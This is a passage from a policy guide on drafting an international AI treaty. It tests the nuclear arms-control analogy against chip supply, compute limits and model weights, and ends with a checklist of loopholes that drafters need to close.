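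### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Much of the case for an AI treaty borrows from nuclear arms control, and there are good reasons to be suspicious of the comparison. Private companies build the leading AI models, the models have many ordinary uses, and anyone with a copy of the weights can make another and send it over the internet, which is impossible with a warhead.

Belfield likens advanced chips to uranium and AI training to enrichment, because both processes depend on an input that is hard to produce. AI may be easier to control in this respect, because many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59. Belfield would therefore copy Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let countries import large numbers of advanced chips only if they met an international agency's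 safeguards. Without such a rule, a country could become a "compute haven" where developers go to avoid regulation.

Private ownership is a weak objection to this, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already governs a huge private industry and Belfield expects that regulators could concentrate on between five and ten companies. The many ordinary uses of chips are a harder problem, but fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made are relevant, so most computing would be unaffected. Unlike uranium, chips also go out of date within a few years, which gives suppliers continuing leverage over their customers.

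The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker for numerical limits. Physics largely determines how much uranium a bomb needs, but researchers keep reducing the compute a model needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Belfield accepts that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if training methods improved greatly or developers learned to train across scattered sites. He also thought in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from an independent chip supply, but Alibaba is now training a model on chips of its own design.

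The comparison with nuclear weapons fails for weights, because inspectors can neither count the copies nor recall them. MIRI concedes that software is "considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nukes", which is why its draft concentrates on hardware. Drafters can reasonably take supply conditions and inspections from the nuclear treaties, but for weights they have to rely on security to prevent leaks.

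### A checklist for any draft

A specific phrase in the agreement should answer each question below. If the answer depends on the drafters' notes or on everyone's good faith, the agreement has a gap, and a government that wants to evade it will find that gap too.

| Question | Warning sign | Explained in |
|---|---|---|
| Would the definition still apply if developers changed their methods? | A closed list of techniques, or the word "primarily" | Define what is controlled |
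| May a party help others to do what it may not do itself? | "Any other state" instead of "anyone" | Write the ban on transfer and assistance |
| Which government answers for a company that works abroad? | Duties that stop at the border, or no deadline for passing laws | Make governments answer for companies and individuals |
| What can a country outside the agreement buy or rent? | Inspection of the imported goods only | Control supplies to countries outside the treaty |
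| Does the total include earlier runs, other developers and models used as teachers? | A limit on "any training run", or a count at only one precision | Set numerical limits and count training compute |
| Can an owner stay below the limit by dividing a cluster or using several providers? | Limits for each site or each contract | Cover chips, clusters and rented computing |
| What must a government do before and after someone leaks the weights? | "Transfer" without a definition, or an exemption for anything public | Control model weights and other things that can be copied |
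| How would inspectors discover that an exception is a pretext? | "National security" with no limit on quantity | Confine exceptions and require complete declarations |
| Can the parties tighten a number before research overtakes it? | A veto for the country with the most to lose | Provide for updates, disputes and withdrawal |
| What does a state still have on the day after it leaves? | A notice period, and nothing about chips or weights | Provide for updates, disputes and withdrawal |
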